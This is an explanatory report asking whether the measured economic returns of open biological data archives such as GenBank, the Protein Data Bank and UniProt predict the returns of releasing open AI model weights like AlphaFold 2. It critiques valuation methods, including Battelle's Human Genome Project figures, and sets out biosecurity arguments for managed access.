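# Whether the measured returns of open biological data predict the returns of open model weights

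## Archives, prediction databases and model weights

Open biological data are records of DNA, proteins and other biological material that anyone may search and download for free. Governments and charities have paid for such collections for decades, and economists who have tried to value them report large returns. Since 2021, some laboratories have also given away trained AI models, which predict results that nobody has measured. Advocates of open release argue that because free data brought such large returns, laboratories should also let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. Whether this argument holds depends on what the economists measured and how people's use of weights differs from their use of data.

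### Proteins and the archives that describe them

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which almost all organisms use the same 20. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin folds to form a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, and the shape of the pocket lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

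Determining a protein's structure costs much more than determining its sequence. Three letters of DNA encode each amino acid, so anyone who has read a gene can work out the protein's sequence without further lab work. Measuring a structure requires an experiment, traditionally growing a crystal of the protein and recording how X-rays scatter off it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that one structure takes months to years of work and roughly $100,000 or more. Public databases therefore hold sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins, but measured structures for fewer than 0.1% of them.

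Four names recur in the economic studies. The Human Genome Project, an international research programme, finished reading human DNA in 2003, and with it essentially the full set of human protein sequences. Its data went into public DNA archives, which are curated stores that users can search and download from. One is GenBank, where laboratories worldwide submit the DNA sequences they produce. A single human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters; GenBank held 60 trillion in October 2026, according to *Now Available* (2026), a notice from NCBI, the US government centre that runs the archive.

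The Protein Data Bank stores measured structures as lists of atomic coordinates. Researchers deposit the structures themselves, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. They usually keep an entry confidential while a journal reviews the paper, for up to a year. RCSB PDB (2026), the archive's American branch, counted 260,724 entries on 1 October, about four fifths of them from X-ray crystallography. Many entries are repeat measurements, and Hill and Stein put the number of distinct protein structures at around 130,000.

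UniProt holds protein sequences, with notes on what each protein does. *Developing SCL2205* reports that more than 95% of the sequences are translations of DNA that researchers had already sent to the public DNA archives. Software annotates most entries. Expert curators, who read the literature and weigh the evidence, maintain a much smaller reviewed part called Swiss-Prot, which had 576,073 entries in November 2026, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). Curators also decide what to leave out. Of roughly 200 million entries present in January 2026, UniProt had marked nearly 59 million for removal, mostly to cut redundancy, according to *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026). The sequences remain in a separate store but no longer appear in ordinary searches. This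 work is ongoing and needs continued funding. *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026) reports that the Commission granted UniProt another €30 million in October 2026.

EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, hosts about 30 open resources, including UniProt and the European branch of the Protein Data Bank. It hosts most of them with partners. Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026), a valuation that EMBL-EBI commissioned, estimates that about 520,000 people a year use these resources directly.

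### What weights are

AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in late 2020, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Like other neural networks, it is a long calculation. The code fixes the order of the operations, and the weights are the numbers that the operations multiply and add. Training sets these numbers. A program runs the model on proteins whose structures laboratories have already measured, compares each predicted structure with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

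To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 first collects related sequences from other organisms. Two positions that tend to change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein, and the model uses such patterns to place each amino acid. It also gives a confidence score for every position. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 on a scale where the assessors treat 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winning teams had rarely scored above 40.

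Weights are files. DeepMind's download for AlphaFold 2 includes five sets from the 2020 contest and five more that DeepMind fine-tuned, meaning that it trained them further and changed their numbers, so that the model would estimate its own errors. Anyone with the files and the code can run the model or fine-tune it again. Unity, a university computing cluster, lists in *Parameters of AlphaFold* a copy that it downloaded in February 2023 and keeps for its users. When EMBL-EBI makes a correction, the next visitor to its website sees it, but DeepMind cannot update the cluster's copy in this way.

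### One protein, three routes

A researcher studying transient neonatal zinc deficiency, a disorder that involves the human zinc transporter ZNT2, might want to know which parts of the protein chain cross the cell's membranes and where the zinc binds.

She would look first for a measured structure in the Protein Data Bank. The search takes minutes and needs only a web browser and enough knowledge of structural biology to judge the quality of the results. Since October 2026, an AI agent has been able to run the search for her through a trial server, which RCSB PDB describes in *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026). But her protein may not be there. Even in Swiss-Prot, which favours important proteins, Hill and Stein found that only 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold. If nobody has measured hers, she can find a structural biology laboratory to do it and wait months or years.

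The same search in the AlphaFold Database returns a predicted structure. The database offers over 260 million predicted structures for academic and commercial use, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. DeepMind and its partners have already done the computing, so she again needs only a browser and a few minutes. EMBL-EBI's introductory course, *Navigating the AlphaFold database*, is open to anyone, though EMBL-EBI considers undergraduate-level knowledge of structural biology an advantage.

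A stored prediction can become outdated, though, as ZNT2's did. The database's predicted structure was based on UniProt's sequence from April 2021, and UniProt later inserted about 50 amino acids. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 631 of the 20,504 human entries, about 3%, conflicted with the UniProt release of June 2025. The database had been falling behind for several years, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025), but EMBL-EBI has since updated it to match the June 2025 release.

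Tsitsa and colleagues did not have to wait for the update, because they could run AlphaFold 2 themselves on the corrected ZNT2 sequence. They found that the insertion mattered for the predicted structure and the location of the membrane-spanning and zinc-binding regions. Running the weights is the third route, and its difficulty depends on the tool. According to DeepMind's instructions, a full installation of AlphaFold 2 needs a Linux machine, a modern NVIDIA graphics processor and up to 3 terabytes of disk. The disk space is for genetic databases that the software searches on every run, so someone who has the weights still relies on the archives.

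ColabFold, a modified version of AlphaFold that runs in a browser on Google's computers, is much easier to use. It requires only a Google account, according to Sydney Informatics Hub's *Running AlphaFold with ColabFold on Google Colab*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AlphaFold A practical guide Online Tutorial* (2024) describes EMBL-EBI's course on using AlphaFold 2 as three hours long and suitable for undergraduates. Sydney Informatics Hub's *Introduction to AlphaFold* estimates that the prediction itself takes hours or days for many proteins.

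For a single natural protein, running the weights is slower than looking up the answer but still feasible. The weights matter more when no stored answer exists, as with a mutated protein or one designed from scratch. Fewer cases lack a stored answer as the database grows. In March 2026, EMBL-EBI announced that it had added millions of protein complexes (proteins bound to one another), which users would otherwise have had to compute themselves.

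### Forms of release

In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights and opened the free AlphaFold Database with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. The database added another 560,000 in December 2021 and held over 200 million by July 2022, covering nearly every protein then known. A study that only compares research before and after July 2021 therefore measures the combined effect of the database and the weights.

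Other developers have released less than this, or more. The examples below come mostly from Understanding AI's account.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Predictions that the owner computed in advance | The AlphaFold Database, taken by itself |
| Hosted access | Use of the model through the owner's website or interface | AlphaFold 3 at its announcement in May 2024 |
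| Weights under restrictions | A copy for approved users, with limits on its use | AlphaFold 3 later on: non-commercial, at DeepMind's discretion, no fine-tuning |
| Open weights | A copy for anyone who wants one | AlphaFold 2 |
| Weights with training code and data | Everything needed to train the model again | OpenFold, an academic reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 |

Licences affect who can use a model's weights. Anyone could download AlphaFold 2's weights from the start, but the first licence ruled out commercial use, which kept drug companies from building on them. The current licence allows it, according to NVIDIA's *deepmind / alphafold2*. Code and weights can also have different terms. DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 3's source code under a permissive licence but controls who gets the weights.

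The last row of the table matters to people who want to change a model, not only run it. DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 2's training code and some of its training data, in particular the alignments of related sequences it had computed from public archives. Recomputing them took so much computing power that many groups fine-tuned the released weights instead. OpenFold used four million hours of donated computing time to compute the alignments, then published them with its own training code.

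### What economists mean by a return

The studies attach the word "return" to at least four different quantities.

Economic output measures activity by totaling the sales that economists trace to a project, often including suppliers' sales. A laboratory that pays $10,000 for processors to run a model adds $10,000 to output, even though the payment is a cost to the laboratory.

A benefit-cost ratio divides the estimated yearly benefit by the yearly cost. Users don't pay for access to an open archive, so the benefit has no price and has to be inferred. Frontier Economics draws on a survey of users to give four estimates of the benefit of EMBL-EBI's resources in the same year: £1.7 billion that users say they would pay for access, £5.8 billion for the time they spend with the resources, £6.3 billion in returns on the research that the resources make possible, and £11.8 billion for the working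 time the resources save. Dividing each by the same cost gives ratios that differ by up to a factor of seven.

The social rate of return is society's yearly gain from research as a percentage of the amount spent on it. At a rate of 20%, £100 of research yields £20 a year. Some of that may go to patients or rival firms, and the funder may get none of it.

Measuring the effect on later research involves no money. Hill and Stein illustrate it with the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who knew that a protein called Bouncer on the zebrafish egg was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Her team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed it by experiment. Curators linked the resulting paper to eight proteins, so each gains one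 publication in Hill and Stein's data, or an eighth of one if the paper is counted only once. The economists then compare proteins that got their first structure from AlphaFold with proteins that already had a measured one. The second group stands in for what would have happened without the release.

A return measured for an archive may not predict the return of a set of model weights, because the two differ in who bears the costs and in what users could do without them. EMBL-EBI and its funders pay to curate and serve the data, so the archive's benefit-cost ratio includes their spending. People who download weights pay for their own computing, which a ratio based only on the developer's costs would omit. A biologist who lost access to GenBank would have to sequence the DNA again or do without it, but one who couldn't download AlphaFold 2's weights could still look up 200 million of its predictions.

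## Three views on whether archive returns carry over to weights

Advocates of open weights seldom cite an archive's benefit-cost ratio. Most describe what openness does for research without stating the link to the economic studies. People who favour tighter control rarely mention those studies either. Both sides' reasons still amount to three arguments: that archive returns carry over to weights, that weights are a different kind of good, and that the archive studies did not measure openness.

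### Weights as another kind of open data

The case for carrying the returns over has four premises:

1. A data file and a weights file both cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's copy leaves no less for anyone else.
2. Free release therefore reaches users whom the owner did not foresee.
3. Those users build new things with what they receive, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaFold 2 on open archives.
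4. Economists have found large returns from giving biological data away.
5. So giving weights away should bring large returns too.

The point about copying comes from the economics of public goods. Tsipouri, Liarti and colleagues, in *The Economic Impact of Open Science*, credit Paul David with much of the economic case for opening publicly funded research. In this account, using knowledge does not deplete it, and its owner can hardly keep it from others once it is released. Weight files have both properties. Running the weights is different, because a processor busy with one laboratory's proteins is not available for another's.

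There is good evidence that open archives reach unexpected users. Industry and hospitals made up 10% of respondents to the 2016 valuation of EMBL-EBI and 20% of respondents to the 2026 one, and more than a third of the 2026 respondents had built further databases or tools from its data. The developer of ModelAngelo, a tool that helps researchers interpret images of large molecules, also told Frontier Economics that there was no viable alternative to the Protein Data Bank and a sister archive for training it. Models have had similar offshoots. According to Understanding AI, Meta used parts of OpenFold's architecture in its own structure predictor, but not its weights.

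In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral explicitly reasons from open data to open models. She cites a return of 141 to 1 on US spending on the Human Genome Project and urges Congress to invest in AI with the same enthusiasm. She wants part of the money to pay for an open, public language model that civic institutions could use. She also wants governments and companies to agree on rules for keeping such models open, as the genome project's partners did in Bermuda when they agreed to publish DNA sequences within 24 hours. Coral grants that the comparison is imperfect, because AI has no defined endpoint and many models are already in circulation. The 141 to 1 figure is a bigger problem, because it measures economic activity around a whole research programme, and economists dispute it even as a measure of that. Her proposal also concerns language models, not biological ones.

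Rosemberg, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Benefits of Open Science*, go further and estimate the economic value of the open weights of BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers developed together and released in July 2022. Their study, commissioned by the publisher PLOS, groups data, software and models together as open research outputs. They assumed that everyone who downloads BLOOM intends to run it, and that an hour of use is worth the $20 it costs to rent suitable processors. They multiplied this price by nearly 4.9 million downloads and by an assumed number of hours, which gave a value of $2.3 billion to $7.9 billion, compared with a training cost of a little over $9 million.

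These totals imply 24 to 81 hours of use for every recorded download. That is a lot, given that the hosting website counts requests for model files as downloads and so can count one user many times. When the same authors valued the Natural History Museum's digitised specimens, they were much more cautious. They counted only 1% of downloads as research and assumed that at most half of the resulting projects depended on digital access. Applying the 1% share alone would cut BLOOM's value to between $23 million and $79 million.

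The $20 is also a cost to the user, paid to whoever owns the processors. The release of BLOOM is worth only what users would have paid beyond that, which cannot be inferred from the rental price. Some users could also have run a different open model. BLOOM's multibillion-dollar figure is therefore weak evidence that releasing weights brings returns like those of archives, even setting aside whether a language model resembles a biological one.

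Other supporters reach the same conclusion about release without citing an economic figure. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold, worried in 2018 that industrial laboratories would do the best research on protein structure and leave "mere breadcrumbs" for academics. He later told Understanding AI that watching companies restrict their language models had made him "more of a true open source advocate". Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), including AlQuraishi, give three technical reasons in the OpenFold paper for publishing the code and data needed to train a model: researchers need them to take on new tasks, to study how the model learns, and to test how well it works on unfamiliar protein shapes.

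GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes such a test. According to AlQuraishi, a version trained only on the spiral segments of proteins could still predict the rough geometry of their flat, sheet-like segments. Nobody could learn this from a database of predictions or from AlphaFold 2's finished weights. AlQuraishi also wanted an independent copy of AlphaFold 3 so that others could train new variants, possibly on private data. If these reasons are sound, they justify releasing weights and training code whatever the return on GenBank was.

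OpenFold's funding gives a rough idea of what an open model is worth to companies. The project has used about $17 million of donated computing. Split among 37 companies, that is about $460,000 each, which is less than a licence from a commercial supplier, according to Understanding AI. Drug companies pay even though rivals can download the finished model for free. But they also get early access and a vote on research priorities, and they would probably prefer to keep the model to themselves, so their payments do not measure the value of openness alone.

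Archive institutions mostly imply that the returns of open data carry over to open weights. EMBL, the intergovernmental laboratory to which EMBL-EBI belongs, presents AlphaFold as a result of open data. EMBL's *Economic impact report examines the value of open biodata infrastructure* adds that 42% of surveyed users credit the archives with helping AI development. This is evidence that open data helps people build models, but a company can use open data to build a closed model. DeepMind used tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions to help train AlphaFold 3, then at first withheld the new model's weights. EMBL's announcement contains no argument for open weights, but EMBL-EBI has begun to treat models somewhat as it treats data. Its *BioAIrepo* describes a new repository where researchers can share and reuse models trained on life-science data.

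The US government backs open weights for practical and strategic reasons. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls them "essential for academic research" and says that start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports a further motive, the "geostrategic value" of having companies and researchers worldwide build on American models. These arguments concern AI in general, and the plan is more selective about scientific data. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it would have federally funded researchers disclose non-sensitive datasets, but would keep restricted federal data inside secure computing environments.

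Two international documents also support open weights, with conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four benefits: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. It says these depend on how much the developer shares besides the weights. Nobody has quantified most of these benefits. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, names the return on investment in open AI as a subject for future research.

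### Weights as a different kind of good

Those who would treat weights differently reason from what happens after release:

1. Much of an archive's value comes from continuing work. Curators check the data, shared standards let users combine them, and a stable institution keeps them available.
2. A download of weights includes no such service. Users need computing and skill to run the model, and a better one may soon replace it.
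3. Anyone who holds the weights can alter them, strip out safeguards and pass them on, and the developer cannot take them back.
4. Most users want a model's predictions, which a database or a hosted service can supply.
5. So an archive's return does not predict the return of releasing weights, and developers of riskier models should offer hosted access instead.

The valuations themselves support the premise about archives. Frontier Economics conclude that EMBL-EBI's value comes partly from curating, standardising and integrating the data. UniProt costs €14.6 million a year, about 70% of it for human expertise, according to a factsheet by the research institute CSIL (2025). Frontier Economics also interviewed specialists at Genomics England and at a Copenhagen hospital, who use EMBL-EBI's tools to find disease-causing variants in patients' DNA. If EMBL-EBI stopped running the tools, both organisations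 would have to redesign their systems at once and would make fewer diagnoses in the meantime.

That last finding also favours downloadable weights in one respect, because a laboratory with its own copy of a model can keep working if the developer closes its service or changes the terms. Frontier Economics include open access among the sources of EMBL-EBI's value. Rosemberg and colleagues, who want more openness, agree that the value of open resources depends on continued adoption and maintenance. A group such as OpenFold could in principle maintain a model as curators maintain an archive, so the difference between archives and models is partly a matter of funding.

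The fullest statement about weights is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation. It distinguishes a model's "openness" from its "accessibility". Someone who downloads the files still has to understand the code and find the computing power. A hosted service supplies the computing power, requires less expertise, and lets the developer watch for suspicious use. On this account, restricting the weights can increase the number of people who use the model. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop with experts, so this is informed judgement rather than a count of users under each arrangement.

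Their framework sorts tools into four levels of risk and would not restrict every model. People who use a hosted version would face lighter requirements than people who receive the code, data and weights.

| Risk | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
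| Low | Learns from a wide range of protein or DNA sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| High | Learns from the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data on how variants behave | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

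AlphaFold 2 looks closest to the example in the top row, where anyone may download everything. A supporter of managed access could therefore welcome its release and still object to releasing a model of dangerous viruses. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) similarly argues that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warrants oversight. It calls for regulating those models rather than relying on voluntary assessments alone, because developers are under pressure to publish quickly and often know little about biosecurity.

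Some institutions have begun to plan along these lines. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing a pandemic preparedness platform with tiered access to both data and AI tools. In *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, NTI asks government funders such as the US National Institutes of Health to support platforms that host biological models under similar controls.

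Most of these people would restrict access based on risk, not on whether something is data or weights. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif supports managed access to some data on human pathogens because developers could use the data to train or fine-tune dangerous models. Carter and Butchello point out that some archives already restrict access. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. The argument that weights are a different kind of good therefore combines two separate claims, the economists' account of why archives are valuable and the biosecurity researchers' account of why some weights are risky. Neither group has estimated how much scientific value would be lost by offering a hosted service instead of releasing the weights.

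### Returns that never measured openness

A third argument questions the archive figures before anyone applies them to weights:

1. The return to openness is the difference between what people achieve with an open resource and what they would achieve if its owner restricted access to the same resource.
2. The headline studies instead compare an archive with its absence, or add up the activity around it.
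3. They therefore credit openness with everything the archive contributes, including what paying or approved users would have gained anyway.
4. So the headline returns cannot predict what opening a set of weights would bring. Only studies in which access varies can do that.

PathOS, a European Commission-funded research project on the effects of open science, comes closest to stating this view. Its *Assessing the impact of open research data* recommends that a cost-benefit analysis compare outcomes with a scenario "where the data is not openly available". Its *Methodological note on the CBA of Open Science practices* (2025) builds its method on the same comparison. PathOS offers this as a rule for evaluating open science. The conclusion that the headline returns provide no evidence about weights goes a step further, and it follows from the rule if the studies behind those returns broke it.

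The study of UniProt, a test case for the PathOS method, shows how hard the rule is to follow. CSIL estimated yearly benefits of €373 million to €565 million, or 26 to 39 times the cost. But its factsheet presents the survey answers under the question of what would have happened if UniProt did not exist. Between 52% and 74% of users agreed with each of four statements, including that they could not have recreated the data themselves. In *A cost benefit analysis framework for Open Science*, which presents the method, Catalano (2025) notes that UniProt has "no single comparable alternative". CSIL had little to compare the open UniProt with, because nobody could observe a closed one.

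Suppose, for illustration, that a subscriber-only UniProt would have delivered 80% of the benefits. Openness would then account for €75 million to €113 million a year, and the existence of the database for the other €298 million to €452 million. The study's total would be the same if the subscribers' share were 20%. According to EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt*, the aim was to compare the cost of creating and running the database with its benefits. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to keep paying, but it does not measure the benefits that would be lost behind a paywall.

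Defenders of the archive figures can reply that an archive depends on the people who send it data, many of whom might not contribute if it charged for access or turned users away. If so, a closed UniProt would be a worse database, and part of the value of UniProt's existence comes from its openness. This is a good reply for archives but a weaker one for weights. DeepMind had already trained AlphaFold 2 when it released the weights in 2021, so the model would have existed even without the release. The value of a finished model's existence can therefore be separated from the value of its openness.

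Requiring openness may discourage people from producing both data and models. Tsipouri and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, which offers no empirical evidence, in which researchers who must publish their data collect less of it or delay their papers to exploit it first. Companies that train biological models face a similar choice. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access to AlphaFold 3 against its parent company's wish to pursue commercial drug discovery. A full estimate of the returns of open weights would subtract the value of any models that companies would not train if they had to give them away.

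The wider literature does little to fill the gap. Tsipouri and colleagues searched for empirical studies of open science's economic impact published since 2000. They found 3,538 distinct records in databases, read 100 papers in full and kept one. They found another 26 studies through citations and reports from outside academic journals. Of the 27 studies, 13 concern open data and four concern open-source software. Trained models are not among the six categories of openness they looked for. They also did not assess whether the studies established cause and effect.

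Discussions of AlphaFold 2 also often credit openness without testing its effect. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, suggests that the model fitted well into laboratory research partly because it was "free, accessible and accurate". That is plausible, but the three qualities arrived together, so comparing research before and after the release cannot show how much an equally accurate but less open AlphaFold 2 would have achieved.

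### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about what the archive figures measure. People who think a closed archive would have attracted little data and few users can attribute most of an archive's estimated value to its openness. Those who think most laboratories would have paid for a subscription will attribute it to having an archive at all. Surveys that ask people to imagine life without the archive cannot settle this, because they don't ask about a closed archive.

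For AlphaFold, the views also differ on whether the model's outputs or its weights produced the gains. Frontier Economics compared the AlphaFold Database with a hypothetical world in which scientists had only the model. Papers that mention the database cover more varied topics than papers that mention the model alone. Since spring 2024, the number of papers mentioning the database has kept growing, while mentions of the model have stayed roughly flat. Frontier Economics does not claim that the database caused these differences. If the database did produce most of the gains, its success supports publishing predictions, which DeepMind could have done without releasing the weights.

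How scientists use weights, and for how long, matters to both sides. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five features of open-weight models, taken from Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, easier customisation, use on one's own computers, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor its use. The first three matter most to a laboratory that fine-tunes the model on its own measurements. The benefits can end early if a newer model replaces the old one. An MIT laboratory released Boltz-1, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, in November 2024, and Boltz-2 followed seven months later. An archive entry may stay useful for decades, but a model's return has to come from its use before scientists switch to a newer model, or from what they build from it.

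Restricted access may preserve only part of the benefit of open weights. Carter and Butchello note that some hosted services let users fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, which would allow some customisation. But such a service would not have allowed OpenFold's experiments on how the model learns, and a drug company may refuse to send it confidential structures. Carter and Butchello's interviewees also warned that checking users' legitimacy before granting access tends to favour established, well-funded institutions and disadvantage researchers in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello accept that reproducibility, peer review and further development often require the full model.

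Finally, the archive valuations compare benefits with running costs and leave out misuse. That may be reasonable for many archives, but a valuation of a model that helps to design pathogens needs to include it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues for the principle that the risk of an open model is the risk it adds to that of the substitutes people already have. Kapoor and colleagues also trace benefits and harms to the same two features, easy customisation and weak monitoring, so a developer cannot simply remove the harms and keep the benefits. The comparison with substitutes applies to benefits too. To a biologist who can already download Boltz-2, another open model is worth only its improvement over Boltz-2, however large the return on the archives used to train both.

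## What the Human Genome Project figures measure

The return of 141 to 1 that Lilian Coral cites for the Human Genome Project comes from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Battelle (2011) estimated that the project, and the research and industry that followed it, had generated $796 billion of US economic output by 2010. The Life Technologies Foundation paid for the study. Life Technologies made gene-sequencing machines, so it was part of the industry Battelle was measuring.

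### How an input-output model works

Economists trace spending through an economy with an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Battelle used a commercial model called IMPLAN, which divides the US economy into more than 420 industries, and added up three effects. The direct effect is the original spending. The indirect effect is the extra sales of suppliers and of their own suppliers. The induced effect comes from employees spending their wages on things like rent and food.

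Suppose a government pays a laboratory $1 million to sequence the DNA of a beetle. The laboratory spends $600,000 on wages and $400,000 on chemicals and equipment. The direct effect is the whole $1 million. Sales by the chemical and equipment makers and their suppliers add $600,000, and workers at the laboratory and these companies add $900,000 by spending their wages. Total output is $2.5 million, so an analyst could report that every public dollar generated $2.50.

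The $600,000 in wages appears on both sides of that ratio, as part of what the government paid and as part of the direct output. When the staff spend their wages, much of that money is counted again as an induced effect. If a freezer failed and the laboratory lost its samples before anyone had read any DNA, the government would have paid $1 million for nothing. The ratio would still be 2.5 to 1, because no part of the $2.5 million depended on learning anything about the beetle. By this measure, a laboratory that did the same work with half the staff would have a smaller economic impact.

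### From $3.8 billion to 141 to 1

The US government spent $3.8 billion on the Human Genome Project between 1988 and 2003, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars. As in the beetle example, Battelle used a model to estimate the output this spending generated, which came to $16.8 billion, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Battelle reached its ratio of 141 to 1 by adding the output of later federal research and of the genomics industry.

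| Source of output | Direct output (billions of 2010 dollars) | Total output (billions of 2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on the project, 1988–2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| Later federal spending on genomics, 2004–2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| Genomics industry, 1993–2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 |
| All three | 264.8 | 796.3 |

Dividing $796.3 billion by the project's $5.6 billion gives 141. The industry accounts for 95% of the total, so the ratio depends almost entirely on how Battelle measured the industry and how much of it is due to the genome project.

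Battelle compiled a database of companies that worked mainly on genomics, took their employment from business records, and used the model to convert jobs into output. Drug companies do many other things, so Battelle counted only an assumed share of their research spending, which reached 20% in 2010. That share came to $9.1 billion that year alone, more than the government had spent on the whole genome project. Battelle counted this private research as output but not as a cost.

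The industry count starts in 1993, ten years before the project finished. The specialist companies employed 15,254 people that year and 37,200 by 2010. Battelle acknowledges that some of these companies were older than the project. It tried to include only those whose products the genome sequence had influenced, but it counted all their genomics jobs, not just the jobs added since. Subtracting the 1993 workforce, on the assumption that those jobs would have existed without the project, would remove about 41% of the 2010 jobs. This correction is crude because the project was already under way by 1993 and some of those early jobs may have depended on it.

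Battelle credited the project with the whole industry on the basis of interviews. The team asked leading figures in genomics where sequencing technology would be without the project, and one replied, "The industry would not exist." These people knew the field well and may be right that the project was essential, but the companies' own investment, earlier research and advances in computing were essential too. If the whole industry were counted as the return on each of these, the same output would be counted several times.

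Gitlin, a policy analyst at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, summarised Battelle's result as one job-year (one person employed for a year) for every $1,000 invested in the project. The average job-year paid $63,700. Customers, investors and other funders must have paid nearly all of that, but the ratio does not count their money as a cost.

### The updates of 2013 and 2021

Battelle's *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013) raised the total to $965 billion for the years 1988 to 2012. The report was prepared for United for Medical Research, a coalition that seeks steady increases in federal medical research funding. Life Technologies, a member of the coalition, made an extra contribution. Dividing the new total by the genome project's cost alone gives a ratio of 178 to 1. Part of the rise from 141 to 1 comes from a revised inflation series, which lowered the project's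 estimated cost from $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars to $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars, even though prices had risen in between.

The update also gives a much lower ratio of roughly 65 to 1. This ratio includes another $9.1 billion that the government had spent on related genomics research by 2012, which brings the total cost to $14.5 billion. The 2011 study counted the output from such later funding but left the funding itself out of the costs. The same correction would have cut the 2011 ratio from 141 to about 62. Even the lower ratios leave out private investment, an omission that critics complained about, according to Cossins in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*.

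By then Battelle was calling the result a "leverage ratio" instead of a return on investment. Newspapers did not always make this distinction. The Day's *Human Genome Project paid off in $966 billion life sciences boom* used the lower ratio but called it a payoff and attributed the full $14.5 billion to the genome project.

Output is also a weak measure of benefit because it counts some value twice. If a company sells a chemical for $100 to a testing firm, which uses it in a $300 test, output is $400 even though the patient has received one $300 test. Economists avoid this by using value added, which subtracts what each business buys from others. The 2013 update puts value added at $462 billion, less than half of output. Dividing that by all $14.5 billion of federal funding gives 32 to 1. This ratio still measures activity, including the researchers' wages, but it is less than a fifth of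 the study's headline ratio.

Simon Tripp and Martin Grueber, who wrote the Battelle study, later returned to the subject at a consultancy. *The Economic Impact and Functional Applications of Human Genetics and Genomics* (Tripp and Grueber, 2021) estimated that human genetics generated $108 billion of direct economic activity in the United States in 2019 and $265 billion in total. The American Society of Human Genetics commissioned the work, with funding from Invitae, a genetic testing company, and Regeneron, a drug company.

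The headline return of 4.75 to 1 divides the $15.5 billion in federal taxes generated by the sector and its suppliers in 2019 by the $3.3 billion the government spent on human genetics research that year. The industry grew out of decades of earlier research, so the 2019 grants can't have produced those taxes. Taxes are also a poor measure of social benefit because they transfer money from workers and companies to the government.

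The $3.3 billion reflects the narrowest of three definitions of genetics research that Tripp and Grueber considered. They chose it to be conservative, and it lowers their estimate of total output, but it also lowers the cost, which raises the ratio. Under their broadest definition, which includes projects that used genetics only as a tool, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone spent more than $14 billion. Using that figure as the cost would probably bring the ratio below 1.5. Tripp and Grueber also warn that genomic medicine may increase healthcare costs in many of its early uses. An input-output study counts higher spending on tests and treatments as a larger economic impact.

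### The economists' objections and the replies

Bruce Weinberg, an economist at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that Battelle had done a conventional analysis reasonably well, but he objected to what such an analysis counts as benefits. "Those aren't the benefits," he said of the people who sequenced the genome, whom he considered a cost of sequencing it. Drake reports in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* that Weinberg thought the project's value was unquestionable and its real benefits, in health for example, were likely to be staggering. He argued that the method doesn't measure those benefits.

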